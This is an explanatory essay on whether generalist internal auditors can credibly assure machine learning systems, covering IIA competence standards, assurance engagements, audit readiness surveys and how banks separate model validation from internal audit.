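# Can Generalist Internal Auditors Assure Machine Learning Systems?

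## Internal audit, assurance and machine learning systems

An organisation's internal auditors check whether its affairs are under control and report to the board, working independently of the managers in charge. They examine purchasing, payroll, data protection and much else using one general method: they establish what should happen, find out what does happen, and explain the difference. They now also examine machine learning systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most internal auditors trained in governance and controls and never learned to build or evaluate such a system. Can they still credibly tell a board that one is under control?

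Many generalist internal auditors already have the job of assuring machine learning systems. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reported that 77 percent of internal audit functions have AI assessments in their audit plans. The audit-software vendor AuditBoard found that only 28 percent of internal audit leaders were confident in their teams' ability to audit AI risks effectively. The gap is wide, although the figures come from different surveys and AuditBoard has some commercial interest in the second.

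Boards are not well placed to fill the gap themselves. A survey by Deloitte and the CAQ, a US body for public company auditors, found that audit committees were doing more to oversee AI while their members' readiness was still developing, Cohn reported in *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (2026). Advisers are telling directors to do more. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), Duggan argues for more active oversight in light of the accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Speakers at a South African conference in November wanted boards to look past policies and risk registers, according to IIA SA's *AI, climate risks highlight need for stronger independent assurance in 2027* (2026). The practical reason for this advice is that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, as Klokner wrote in *AI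 in the Audit Room* (2026), and internal audit often finds the errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

### What an internal audit function is

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, sets the rules for internal audit work in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The head of the function, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board or to one of its committees, such as the audit committee. The board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, and must offer meetings without senior management present. For everyday administration, the chief audit executive often answers to the chief executive. Independence suffers when managers withhold data, press auditors to change a finding, or cut the budget so far that the function can no longer do its work.

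Internal auditors offer two services, advice and assurance. Advice helps managers decide what to do. Assurance gives other people a conclusion they can rely on, based on evidence and measured against stated criteria.

Several other groups also check things, and boards easily confuse their products with an internal auditor's.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
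| Internal audit | Employees or contractors who answer to the board | Governance, risk management and controls anywhere in the organisation | A report to the board and management |
| External audit | An outside accounting firm | Financial statements and, at many US listed companies, the controls behind them | An opinion for investors |
| Certification | An outside certification body | Conformity with a published standard, often one for a management system | A certificate for customers and others |
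| Model validation | Experts who did not build the model | Whether the model is sound and performs as expected for its intended use | Approval, limits on use or a demand for changes |
| AI evaluation | Machine learning researchers and engineers | What a system can do, or how it behaves, in structured tests | Scores and descriptions of behaviour |

An evaluation yields a measurement. Somebody still has to decide whether 94 percent is good enough for the use in question.

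### The three lines

Organisations commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines. According to Mims's (2026) summary in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, management owns and manages risk; specialist risk functions guide, monitor and challenge management; and internal audit gives independent assurance and advice without taking management decisions.

At a manufacturer that pays 40,000 supplier invoices a year, for example, the accounts payable team is the first line. It matches each invoice to an order, and a second person approves every payment above £10,000. A financial control team is the second line. It writes the payment policy, monitors the reports on duplicate payments and questions the accounts payable team when exceptions rise. Internal audit, the third line, samples large payments and checks whether the second person really approved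 them. It also checks whether financial control would have noticed a missing approval, because internal audit covers the second line as well as the first.

According to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by the risk-software vendor Protecht, the UK's Financial Services Authority observed in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from 8 July 2026. Protecht finds little material change in it but objects to a companion statement on risk management, which lets internal auditors take a broad part in work that second-line teams usually do. Protecht argues that safeguards do not resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work.

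The IIA is more relaxed about independence. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), its briefing for boards, cites a survey in which 80 percent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to internal audit's independence in the responsibilities that the second and third lines share, though these are the people whose independence is in question. The issue matters for machine learning because a company may employ only a few people who understand its models, and everyone will want their help. If the chief audit executive temporarily runs the AI risk programme, the IIA requires an independent third party to provide any assurance over it during that time and for twelve months afterwards.

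### An assurance engagement, step by step

The most exact definitions of assurance come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accounting firms. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Internal auditors follow the IIA's standards instead, but the logic is much the same.

An engagement starts with a subject matter, the thing someone will measure or judge. At the manufacturer, it might be the approval of payments above £10,000 during 2026. The auditor sets the scope (which sites, systems and months) and must report to the board any restriction on access that management will not lift.

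Criteria are the standard for judging the subject. Under the IAASB's rules, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and they must be available to the people who will use the report. The payment policy does well on all of these. If the organisation's own criteria are inadequate, the IIA tells auditors to identify better ones in discussion with the board or senior management, and notes that the discussion may lead to advice instead of assurance. The IAASB is stricter, and says a practitioner should normally not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless there are suitable criteria and a reasonable expectation of getting the evidence.

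The auditor then gathers evidence, which has to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Under the IIA's demanding test, evidence is sufficient if another informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 2201* ranks tests of a control by strength. Inquiry, or asking people, is the weakest and is never enough by itself. Next come observation, inspection of documents and, strongest of all, re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares results.

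The auditor reaches a conclusion by comparing the facts with the criteria. If three of 60 sampled payments lacked a second approval, those three are a potential finding, and the auditor works out why the approvals were missing and how much that matters before judging the control as a whole. The final report gives the objectives, the scope and any limits on it, the findings in order of importance, the conclusion, and who will fix what by when.

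The more work the auditor does, the more firmly they can word that conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the approval control operated effectively throughout 2026". Limited assurance involves fewer procedures and more risk, so the auditor says only something like "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the control did not operate effectively". The IAASB still expects limited assurance to be meaningful, which it defines as raising users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If the auditor can reach neither level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to conclude or withdraw. Internal auditors may also give either level, but in many reports they give a rating such as "satisfactory" or "needs improvement"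 without stating which level it represents.

Auditors test both the design and the operation of a control, because either can fail. Design effectiveness means that the control would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. If the clerk who enters an invoice can also approve it, the design is bad however diligent the clerk is. Operating effectiveness means that people carry out the control as designed and have the authority and competence to do so. If an approver clicks through 200 payments without opening one, a well-designed control has failed in operation. The PCAOB adds that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. This difference is very useful to a generalist assessing a machine learning system.

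### What machine learning changes

Now suppose the manufacturer replaces its second approver with a machine learning model. Developers build such a model by choosing a general mathematical form and adjusting its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Here the examples are six years of invoices, some of which turned out to be fraudulent or duplicated. The model gives each new invoice a risk score, and the payment software holds any invoice that scores above a threshold. The full system includes the model, the data feeding it, the software around it and the staff who deal with the held invoices.

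A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data. In conventional software, an auditor can open the settings and see a rule such as a £10,000 limit, but a model's internal numbers contain nothing comparable. The code shows how the developers trained the model, but not what it will do with an invoice from a new supplier. The model can also learn unwanted patterns from the data. *Auditing artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Chartered IIA, the internal auditors' body for the UK and Ireland, gives the example of a program that learns to sift CVs from the records of an employer that has tended to favour one kind of candidate. The program will probably favour the same kind.

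Machine learning outputs also vary in ways that ordinary software's do not. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the general IT controls around it work. This is sensible for a fixed rule, because one proper test shows how the next thousand cases will go. But a chatbot usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random from several likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently twice. The invoice model will normally give identical invoices the same score, but two nearly identical invoices may fall on opposite sides of the threshold for no reason that anyone can readily state. One successful re-performance therefore proves little, and the auditor needs many cases, an error rate and some idea of the uncertainty around it.

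A model's performance shifts with use, even when nobody changes the model, as suppliers change their invoice formats, the company starts buying from a new country, and fraudsters learn what gets through. Practitioners call this drift. Under benchmarking, which the PCAOB permits for automated controls, an auditor who has tested a control once can carry the result into later years after confirming that the program has not changed. Because of drift, that confirmation is not enough for a learned model. If an outside vendor supplies the model, the program may well change without the customer noticing.

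The hardest problem for an auditor is that a machine learning system has no complete specification. The rule "A second person approves payments above £10,000" fully describes what should happen, but nobody can fully describe a suspicious invoice, which is why the company turned to machine learning. The company can set partial criteria, such as catching at least 90 percent of known duplicates and wrongly holding no more than 2 percent of good invoices, but these do not cover kinds of fraud that nobody has thought of. Many organisations have not got even that far. AuditBoard reported that 63 percent had yet to define a formal risk appetite or governance framework for their use of AI. An auditor at such an organisation has nothing to audit against, and the lack of criteria is probably the first useful finding.

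These problems are worse with frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. People use the same model for legal drafting, programming and medical questions, so no list of test cases comes close to covering its uses. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent in accounts payable might query an invoice with the supplier, update the bank details and release the payment. An auditor who checked only the final payment would not learn whether the agent had the authority for each step.

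### Three objects of assurance

"Assurance over AI" can refer to at least three different things, each with its own evidence.

- The organisation's governance of AI. Is somebody accountable for each system? Has the board set limits on risk? Does the list of systems match what staff really use? The evidence is mostly policies, minutes, interviews and a search for systems missing from the list.
- The operation of particular controls. Did an expert approve the invoice model before launch? Did staff review the held invoices within two days, and did anyone act when the monthly accuracy report showed a fall? Auditors answer these by sampling records and repeating the check where they can.
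- The behaviour of the system itself. How many fraudulent invoices does the model miss? Does it hold small suppliers' invoices more often than it should? Here the evidence comes from tests on the model, which someone must design, run and interpret.

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the next. The manufacturer could have a diligent AI committee and complete its accuracy review on time every month for a year, while the model misses a third of duplicate invoices because the test data contained hardly any. An auditor could correctly report that governance is sound and that the review control operated every month, but a director would be wrong to conclude from this that the model works. A model can also perform well in a company with almost no governance, but the board then has little reason to expect it to keep performing well.

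The IIA's terminology leads auditors to focus on governance and controls. The IIA defines assurance as a statement about an organisation's "governance, risk management, and control processes" over a subject, and requires a conclusion on whether those processes are effective. A model's error rate is treated as evidence about the processes. The Chartered IIA passes on similar advice from ISACA, an association for IT auditors: "Focus on controls and governance, not algorithms". This is sensible for a generalist's first AI audit, but inadequate when the model is itself the control, as it is at the manufacturer. Nobody can conclude that the payment control there operates effectively without knowing how well the model distinguishes bad invoices from good ones.

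A generalist can get around this by letting someone else do the measuring. The IAASB distinguishes a direct engagement, in which the auditor measures the subject, from an attestation engagement, in which another party with expertise in the subject measures it and the auditor examines the result. If the company's data scientists report that the model catches 93 percent of duplicates, an auditor can trace the figure to its source, confirm that the test used the version now in use, and look for cases that someone dropped without reporting it. It is harder to judge whether that was the right test to run. The IAASB treats skill in assurance as distinct from expertise in the subject, but it expects the person responsible for the conclusion to have enough of both. The IIA likewise requires internal auditors to have or obtain the competence their work requires.

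## The competence auditors must have and how much they report having

Suppose the manufacturer's chief audit executive puts the invoice model on next year's audit plan. Her staff know purchasing and payments well, but none of them has tested a model. Standard 3.1, the competency rule in the IIA's standards, governs whether they may do the work.

Under Standard 3.1, auditors must possess or obtain the competencies that the job needs, and may perform only services for which they "have or can attain" them. The chief audit executive must ensure that the team collectively has the competencies to perform the services in the internal audit charter, which sets out the function's role, or must obtain those competencies. No single auditor needs every competency, so a purchasing auditor and a statistician could satisfy the rule together. According to PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit*, the explicit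 limit on what auditors may take on is new.

If the manufacturer's charter commits internal audit to giving the board assurance over all of the company's operations, it covers the invoice model from the day the model starts holding invoices. The chief audit executive cannot leave the model to others just because nobody on her team has studied machine learning.

### What a chief audit executive can do about a gap

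The IIA lists several remedies for a shortage of people or skills, including training and outside contractors. The rule that auditors perform only work they can do competently implies two more options that are not on the list, narrowing the engagement or declining it.

- Train the existing team. In an April 2026 poll by Optro, as AuditBoard now calls itself, 61 percent of internal audit leaders reported a focus on reskilling existing staff rather than changing headcount. Training works well for the parts of the job that resemble other audits. The IIA also accepts learning on the job under proper supervision, but a team in which nobody has tested a model has nobody to supervise.
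- Hire a specialist. This is hard for small teams, and most teams are small. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey by the IIA's research partner, put the average function at 4.6 full-time staff in manufacturers with 5,000 or fewer employees. One machine learning hire would be about a fifth of such a team. Financial firms with more than 50,000 employees average 320 auditors and can easily keep a few specialists busy.
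- Bring in someone from outside the team. At the manufacturer the obvious guest auditor is a data scientist who helped build the model, or who sits next to the person who did, so objectivity is a problem. A contractor has no such tie but costs money, and the chief audit executive still needs to know enough to judge the result.
- Narrow the scope. The team could check whether the monthly accuracy review took place and whether anyone acted on it, and state plainly in the report that nobody tested how many bad invoices the model misses. This is honest and cheap. The danger is that directors remember the rating and forget the scope.
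- Decline. The chief audit executive then has to tell the board that a system controlling payments has no independent assurance. Few people enjoy that conversation, but the board learns something true from it and may find the money for a specialist.

In the same survey, 30 percent of heads of internal audit considered their funding insufficient for their responsibilities in 2025, up from 22 percent in 2024. The share of internal audit functions that cut staff rose from 11 to 18 percent. For a company like the manufacturer, it is probably sensible to limit the first audit to controls and contract for a test of the model afterwards.

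A chief audit executive who cannot meet a requirement of the standards must document and communicate the circumstances, what the team did instead, what difference that made and why. So in principle, a board should hear about a competence gap that the team could not close.

### How much "can attain" rules out

Taken alone, the phrase rules out very little, because the IIA sets no deadline for attaining the competence, no level of proficiency and no test. Its examples of evidence that a function conforms include certificates, training records, performance reviews, auditors' assessments of their own skills, and an analysis of the gap between the competencies the audit plan needs and those the team has. The gap analysis would be by far the most informative, but the IIA requires none of them. Under the rule as written, a chief audit executive who has booked a two-day course on AI could argue that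 her team can attain the competence to audit almost anything.

The phrase is stricter when read with the IIA's rules on evidence and care. The evidence must be good enough for another competent person to repeat the work, and auditors must consider how complex the work is and how much of it the objectives require. So auditors must have the necessary competence by the time they draw a conclusion, including any skills, such as test design, that they planned to learn during the audit.

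A workable test, then, is to compare the time it takes to learn a task with the time left before the report is due. Suppose the manufacturer's team has eight weeks. A generalist can learn within days what to look for in a list of machine learning systems. Learning to trace the model's reported catch rate back to the test file and the version now in use might take a week or two, with help from the data team. An auditor who knows no statistics would need much longer than eight weeks to learn to judge whether the test file fairly represents the frauds the company faces. Attacking the model as a capable fraudster would is a specialist skill that no course can teach in three months.

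On this reading, Standard 3.1 excludes some work only if the chief audit executive goes through the engagement task by task, in writing, before it starts. She faces little outside pressure to do this. An external assessor has to review the audit function only once every five years, and can find it satisfactory based on training records.

### Guidance on AI, and what is binding

The IIA (2024) says its Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework, updated in September 2024, helps auditors understand AI risks and identify the controls that manage them. The document has four parts: a history of AI and its uses; advice on finding out how the organisation uses AI; the framework itself, which covers governance, management and internal audit; and a checklist with a glossary. The framework itself takes up eleven pages in the Portuguese edition (The IIA, 2024).

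The advice on getting started is good, and any competent auditor can follow it. Auditors first ask how the organisation uses AI, usually starting with the IT department, and expect the answer to lead them to other departments. They ask the data science team which algorithms it has deployed, on what data, and with what limitations. They ask executives whether there is an AI strategy, who manages the risk and how the board is involved. They also work with management to review or build an inventory that records each system's purpose, users, tool and risks, and who manages and oversees it.

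The technical background is weaker. The framework describes an algorithm as a set of rules for the AI to follow, which fits the old £10,000 approval limit better than a model whose behaviour comes from six years of invoices. It uses IBM's list of four types of AI and acknowledges that two of them do not exist. Its examples of chatbots include Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini seven months before the update. This background will not mislead an auditor checking an inventory, but it will not help one who has to question a data scientist about a test.

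The IIA also says the framework emphasises reasonable assurance because AI is complex. It probably means only that assurance is never absolute. But the IAASB uses the term for the higher of two levels of assurance, and an auditor would need far more than a checklist to provide that level.

In 2026 the IIA added four members-only questionnaires, the *AI Framework Support Tools*. One covers the board's oversight of AI, and another covers management's handling of AI risks and controls. The third helps enterprise risk staff assess how well management identifies and monitors those risks, and the fourth helps audit committees judge whether the audit plan gives AI enough coverage. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced them in August, along with a set of prompts for auditors who use chatbots in their own work. Questionnaires are a reasonable start, but they rely on inquiry alone,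 and a manager who answers every question about model monitoring sincerely can still be mistaken about the model.

The profession has a competency framework for grading internal auditors. PwC describes the 2021 version as having three levels of competency and a summary of key knowledge areas, tied to the 2017 standards. The IIA now aligns its courses with what it calls the Internal Auditing Competency Framework. One course, the *AI Enabled Internal Audit Certificate Program*, includes practical exercises in research, data analysis and reporting with ChatGPT and other tools. The levels help a chief audit executive compare auditors, but someone still has to decide which level the invoice model requires, and in which subject.

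Auditors do not have to follow the AI Auditing Framework. The IIA's mandatory material consists of its standards and its Topical Requirements, which set a minimum for audits of particular subjects. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the IIA issued four Topical Requirements, covering cybersecurity, third parties, organisational behaviour and resilience. The dates for the first three come from UHY (2026), an accounting firm, and the date for resilience comes from the IIA's *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026).

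| Topical Requirement | Effective from | How it could touch the invoice model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 5 February 2026 | An intruder could alter the model or its data |
| Third-party | 15 September 2026 | A vendor supplies or hosts the model |
| Organisational behaviour | 15 December 2026 | Staff do not dare to overrule the model |
| Organisational resilience | 30 April 2027 | Payments stop if the model fails |

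None of the four requirements is about AI. The IIA (2025) listed eight more topics it expected to cover in the next few years, including bribery, people management and sustainability, but AI was not among them. Each requirement takes effect twelve months after the IIA issues it, so one on AI could not take effect before December 2027.

The IIA stressed in *The Institute of Internal Auditors Releases the Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* that the requirements do not force an internal audit function to audit a subject. They apply when the subject is in the audit plan, comes up during an engagement or is requested, and the function's risk assessment supports including it. In one IIA example, which is close to the manufacturer's situation, a team auditing accounts payable learns of cyber risks in a web-based process for requesting purchase orders and has to apply the cybersecurity requirement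 to that part of the audit.

The team would also have to record its reasons for leaving out any part of the cybersecurity requirement, according to the IIA's explanation of the rules. There is no equivalent requirement for machine learning, so an auditor of accounts payable who never looks at the model's error rate breaks no AI-specific rule. A requirement for AI would make auditors document that omission, though it would not make them competent.

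ISACA, the IT auditors' association, has gone further by launching a certification, Advanced in AI Audit, in 2025. It is for people who already hold an audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. Passing is decent evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and the usual controls, but much weaker evidence that they could design a test of the invoice model, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't require them to design one.

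### The work, task by task

"Competence to audit AI" covers too many different skills to be very useful as a single category. An audit of the invoice model that extends to the model's behaviour involves at least nine tasks.

Four of them are close to ordinary audit work. The auditor checks that the inventory of systems is complete. They review governance to establish who is responsible for the model and what limits the board has set. They test access and change controls, which determine who can alter the model, its threshold or its data, and who must approve the changes. They also follow data lineage, from the original invoices to the files that developers used for training and testing. An auditor who has traced a payment from order to ledger can learn to trace a data file, though they may need help with the database.

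Auditors must also be able to choose a ​suitable metric. Suppose 200 of the manufacturer's 40,000 invoices a year are duplicates. A model that never holds any invoice is right 99.5 percent of the time but catches no duplicates. An auditor who judges it by accuracy will rate it highly. The useful figures are the share of duplicates that the model catches and the share of good invoices that it wrongly holds.

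Test design means choosing which invoices go into the test, including enough rare and awkward ones, and excluding any that the developers used in training. A model can score very well on examples it has already learned from. It is easy to include training invoices by mistake, and the final score does not show that this has happened.

Statistical inference means working out how far to trust a result. If the model catches 93 of 100 duplicates drawn at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 86 to 97 percent. The company's target is 90 percent, so the test does not show that the model meets it. If the model catches 930 of 1,000, the observed rate is still 93 percent, but the interval narrows to about 91 to 94 percent, so the test does show that the model meets the target.

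An adversarial tester tries to make the model fail, for example by resubmitting a paid invoice with a space added to its number or splitting one large bill into six small ones. A test file built from past invoices shows how well the model detects old kinds of fraud, but a fraudster studying the system will look for new ones.

Interpretation means connecting the results with how the company works. Suppose the model just meets both of its targets, catching 180 of the 200 duplicates and wrongly holding 2 percent of the 39,800 good invoices, or 796. Staff then have 976 held invoices to review, and more than four in five of them are fine. People who find that most alarms are false tend to dismiss them without checking. The model would then meet its specification while the payment control as a whole failed. To foresee this, the auditor needs some knowledge of both statistics and accounts payable.

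Professional training covers these tasks roughly as follows, though plenty of individuals know more than their job title suggests.

| Task | Generalist auditor | IT auditor | Bank model validator | Machine learning evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Governance review | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Access and change controls | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
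| Data lineage | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Metric choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test design | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical inference | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Interpretation | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Generalists get "partly" for statistical inference because many of them learn to sample transactions and estimate an error rate. That helps, but in an ordinary sample it is clear what counts as an error, since each payment either has a second approval or lacks one. IT auditors get "partly" for adversarial testing because some of them know penetration testing (trying to break into a system), but fooling a model with a valid-looking invoice takes different knowledge.

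Machine learning evaluators also have gaps: they rarely learn how to establish that an inventory is complete, how to protect their independence from the managers who commission the test, or how to word a conclusion for a board. Nobody in the table has all the necessary skills, which is a fairly strong argument for mixed teams and for the IIA's decision to judge competence collectively. A chief audit executive cannot get all those skills by replacing her generalists with data scientists.

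### Using AI and auditing AI

Surveys of internal auditors and AI are now common, but most of their questions are about auditors using AI in their own work, such as summarising documents, drafting reports or picking out odd transactions. Auditing AI means reaching a conclusion about somebody else's system, and a team can be good at either task but poor at the other.

The advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 119 chief audit executives in August 2025. It found that 83 percent of audit functions were piloting or using AI and another 12 percent planned to within a year. More than 70 percent of the executives rated a culture of innovation, and better use of data analytics and generative AI in audits, as important or extremely important priorities for 2026. The executives had low confidence that they would achieve their own goals for AI in audit work. These figures don't measure whether they could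 audit a model.

A later set of Gartner figures has the same limitation. Markovic (2026), in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, reported that 93 percent of teams used AI, only 15 percent had structured use cases, and 54 percent of chief audit executives were not measuring the value. Auditors who do not measure whether their own AI tools work may not be well placed to criticise how another department measures its model, but this is a guess that Gartner did not test.

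Training also focuses more on using AI than on auditing it. The IIA's July 2026 article *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* is mostly about prompts, AI agents that review audit files and getting auditors to experiment. One company in the article, the insurer MetLife, teaches the two subjects separately. Nancy Hom runs boot camps there on "Using AI" and workshops on "Auditing AI". In the workshops, business auditors take a real case and practise scoping an audit and testing baseline governance controls, using the company's AI policy as the standard. This is a good syllabus for generalists, and almost all of it falls in the top rows of the table above.

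Using AI teaches auditors something about how it fails, but not how to test it. Anyone who has worked with a chatbot for a month knows that it can give two different answers to the same question and that a well-written answer can be wrong. The Internal Audit Foundation goes further in its report *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, arguing that auditors who use AI build the technical understanding they need to tell legitimate activity from fraud committed with AI. That seems partly right, but a month with a chatbot does not teach anyone to choose a metric or to notice training examples in a test file.

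### What the surveys of readiness asked

AuditBoard found 28 percent of leaders confident, the figure that comes closest to measuring readiness to audit AI. Chambers, a senior adviser to AuditBoard, wrote up the survey with the company in *Focus on the Future*. The research firm Panterra questioned 213 people in North America and Europe in 2025, and AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025) announced the results on 12 November. AuditBoard commissioned the survey, and the respondents volunteered from its customer panel. The company calls them internal audit leaders, although 14 percent were in practitioner or operational roles.

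The 28 percent is about 60 people. AuditBoard does not publish the question or the answer options, which matters more than the sample size. If "somewhat confident" was an option and AuditBoard left it out of the 28 percent, the other 72 percent could include many people who think their teams would manage. The panel may also be unrepresentative, since companies that buy audit software may be better equipped than average. It is reasonable to conclude that many audit leaders have doubts, but unwise to quote the 28 percent as a measurement of the profession.

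A year later the company published another survey, *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (Optro, 2026), dated 1 December, in which 56 percent of internal audit teams named lagging on AI as their top strategic risk. Bramwell (2026), in *More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI*, reported the findings as a sign of growing worry that the profession is falling behind. An audit team can lag by not using AI or by being unable to audit it, and these problems have different remedies.

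A fraud survey by the Internal Audit Foundation and AuditBoard has a larger sample and prints its questions. It covered 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America in the last quarter of 2025. One question was "How prepared is your internal audit team to detect AI-enabled fraud?" Of the 372 who answered, 62 percent chose unprepared or minimally prepared, and 36 percent chose moderately or very prepared. The most common obstacles were a lack of suitable tools (57 percent) and a lack of staff with the right skills (55 percent).

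These answers are about fraud by criminals who use AI against the organisation, for instance with fake invoices or cloned voices. A team could be prepared to spot a forged invoice and not know how to test the model that screens invoices. The Foundation's press release, *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026), is also less precise than the survey. It states that four in ten leaders thought their functions adequately prepared to "detect or respond to" such fraud, but the question covered only detection, and the 36 percent includes people who chose "moderately".

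The Foundation ran the Pulse survey from 23 October to 2 December 2025, with sponsorship from Optro. It also has 373 respondents, each the most senior internal auditor in their organisation. The two reports probably draw on the same survey, because they give matching counts for the size of organisations and audit functions, and their printed question numbers fit into one sequence without conflict. Citing both as independent evidence of strained audit functions would probably count the same people twice.

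In the Pulse survey, the Foundation asked audit leaders how they expected to divide their plans over the next twelve months among a list of areas, which did not include AI. Cybersecurity gets 9 percent of the average plan and other IT work 8 percent. Audits of AI presumably fall under those areas or under operational reviews. Loupe reports that 77 percent of audit functions have AI assessments in their plans, which is compatible with the Pulse figures because an assessment may take one auditor only a week. Neither source shows how much work internal auditors do on machine learning systems.

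### Why confidence is a poor measure of competence

Even a perfect survey of confidence would leave the main question open, because respondents can interpret "audit AI risks" differently. Suppose two chief audit executives have identical teams. One takes the phrase to mean reviewing the AI policy, the committee minutes and the inventory, and she is rightly confident that her team can do it. The other thinks it means testing whether the invoice model misses too many duplicates, and he rightly lacks that confidence. The survey would record a difference between the teams even though they are equally capable.

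Knowing more can also make people less comfortable. In the fraud survey, leaders with no familiarity with AI-enabled fraud rated the risk to their organisation at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and those with minimal familiarity rated it at 2.8. Leaders who were very or extremely familiar with such fraud gave an average rating of 3.4. These ratings measure perceived risk rather than confidence, and people at heavily targeted organisations may have had more reason to learn about the fraud. Still, auditors who have just learned what test design involves could plausibly feel less ready than they did the year before.

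Low confidence can also accompany good practice. A chief audit executive who knows that nobody on her team can judge a test file will hire a contractor or narrow the scope. One who doesn't know that test files need judging would probably report higher confidence, but her board has more reason to worry, because she will send the usual team and sign the usual report.

None of these surveys measured competence, because none of them tested it. Researchers could build a test without much difficulty by giving a few dozen auditors the same file on an invoice model, with known faults planted in it: a threshold change that nobody approved, a system missing from the inventory, training invoices in the test set, and an accuracy figure that hides missed duplicates. They could then compare which faults generalists, IT auditors and model validators found, with and without a short course. Given the division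 of skills described above, most generalists should find the unapproved change and the missing system but miss the training invoices in the test set. How much a week of training would change that is unknown, and the answer would help a chief audit executive choose between a course and a contractor.

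## How banks divide model validation from internal audit

Large banks employ both model testers and internal auditors, and they keep the two jobs separate. They use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how much they could lose in a bad week. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes who should check these models. The OCC supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The two agencies replaced it in April 2026, but the 2011 text explains the work in much more detail.

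Under SR 11-7, developers build a model, and the business unit that uses it is accountable for its performance. Validators test the model, and they generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in the result. Internal auditors check that the whole process works. This arrangement follows the three lines model, with validators as the specialists in the second line.

The purpose is to limit model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. For example, a bank may make bad loans if it builds a credit model on data from salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed, even if the model's mathematics is correct.

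### How validators test a model

A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on its loan within a year. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided the validation of such a model into three parts.

Validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness by reading the developers' documentation and judging whether the method, variables and data suit the model's purpose. If all the data come from years when few businesses failed, for example, nobody knows how well the model will work in a recession. Validators also run sensitivity tests, such as raising a borrower's debt slightly to see whether the estimated chance of default changes by a sensible amount. A huge jump suggests an unstable model. They also try extreme values to find where the model stops working. Validators should do all this before the bank first uses the model and again after any material change.

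Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Validators check that its input data are still accurate and complete, and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare its estimates with a benchmark, such as scores from a credit bureau. A difference does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction, and the supervisors warned banks against being too reassured by a match. Validators also study overrides, the cases in which loan officers ignore the model. If officers override it often, or are usually right when they do, the model probably needs revision.

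In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. The main technique is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model predicts that 100 of 5,000 businesses will default, and 130 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely take the number above 120. But a downturn hits many businesses at once, so the extra defaults may be due to the economy rather than a flaw in the model. To decide which, a validator has to know both the model and the market for small business loans.

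If validators find serious flaws, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixes them. The supervisors also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, although that review could simply confirm earlier work.

### Effective challenge

The supervisors wanted models to face effective challenge, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a bank can lack any one of them. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on launching models on time has poor incentives, and an expert whose reports go to a junior manager lacks influence, however good the reports are.

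Users challenge models too, but the Federal Reserve and OCC didn't trust them to do it impartially. A trader will complain about a model that overstates his risk much sooner than about one that understates it.

The supervisors also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. A generalist auditor can check for such cases in an afternoon using the validation reports and change records.

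### What the supervisors asked of internal audit

The Federal Reserve and OCC expected internal auditors to evaluate whether a bank's model risk management was "comprehensive, rigorous, and effective", and to report their findings to the board or its delegate. Internal audit's role, they wrote, "is not to duplicate model risk management activities". Auditors who did validation work themselves could not take part in the overall assessment.

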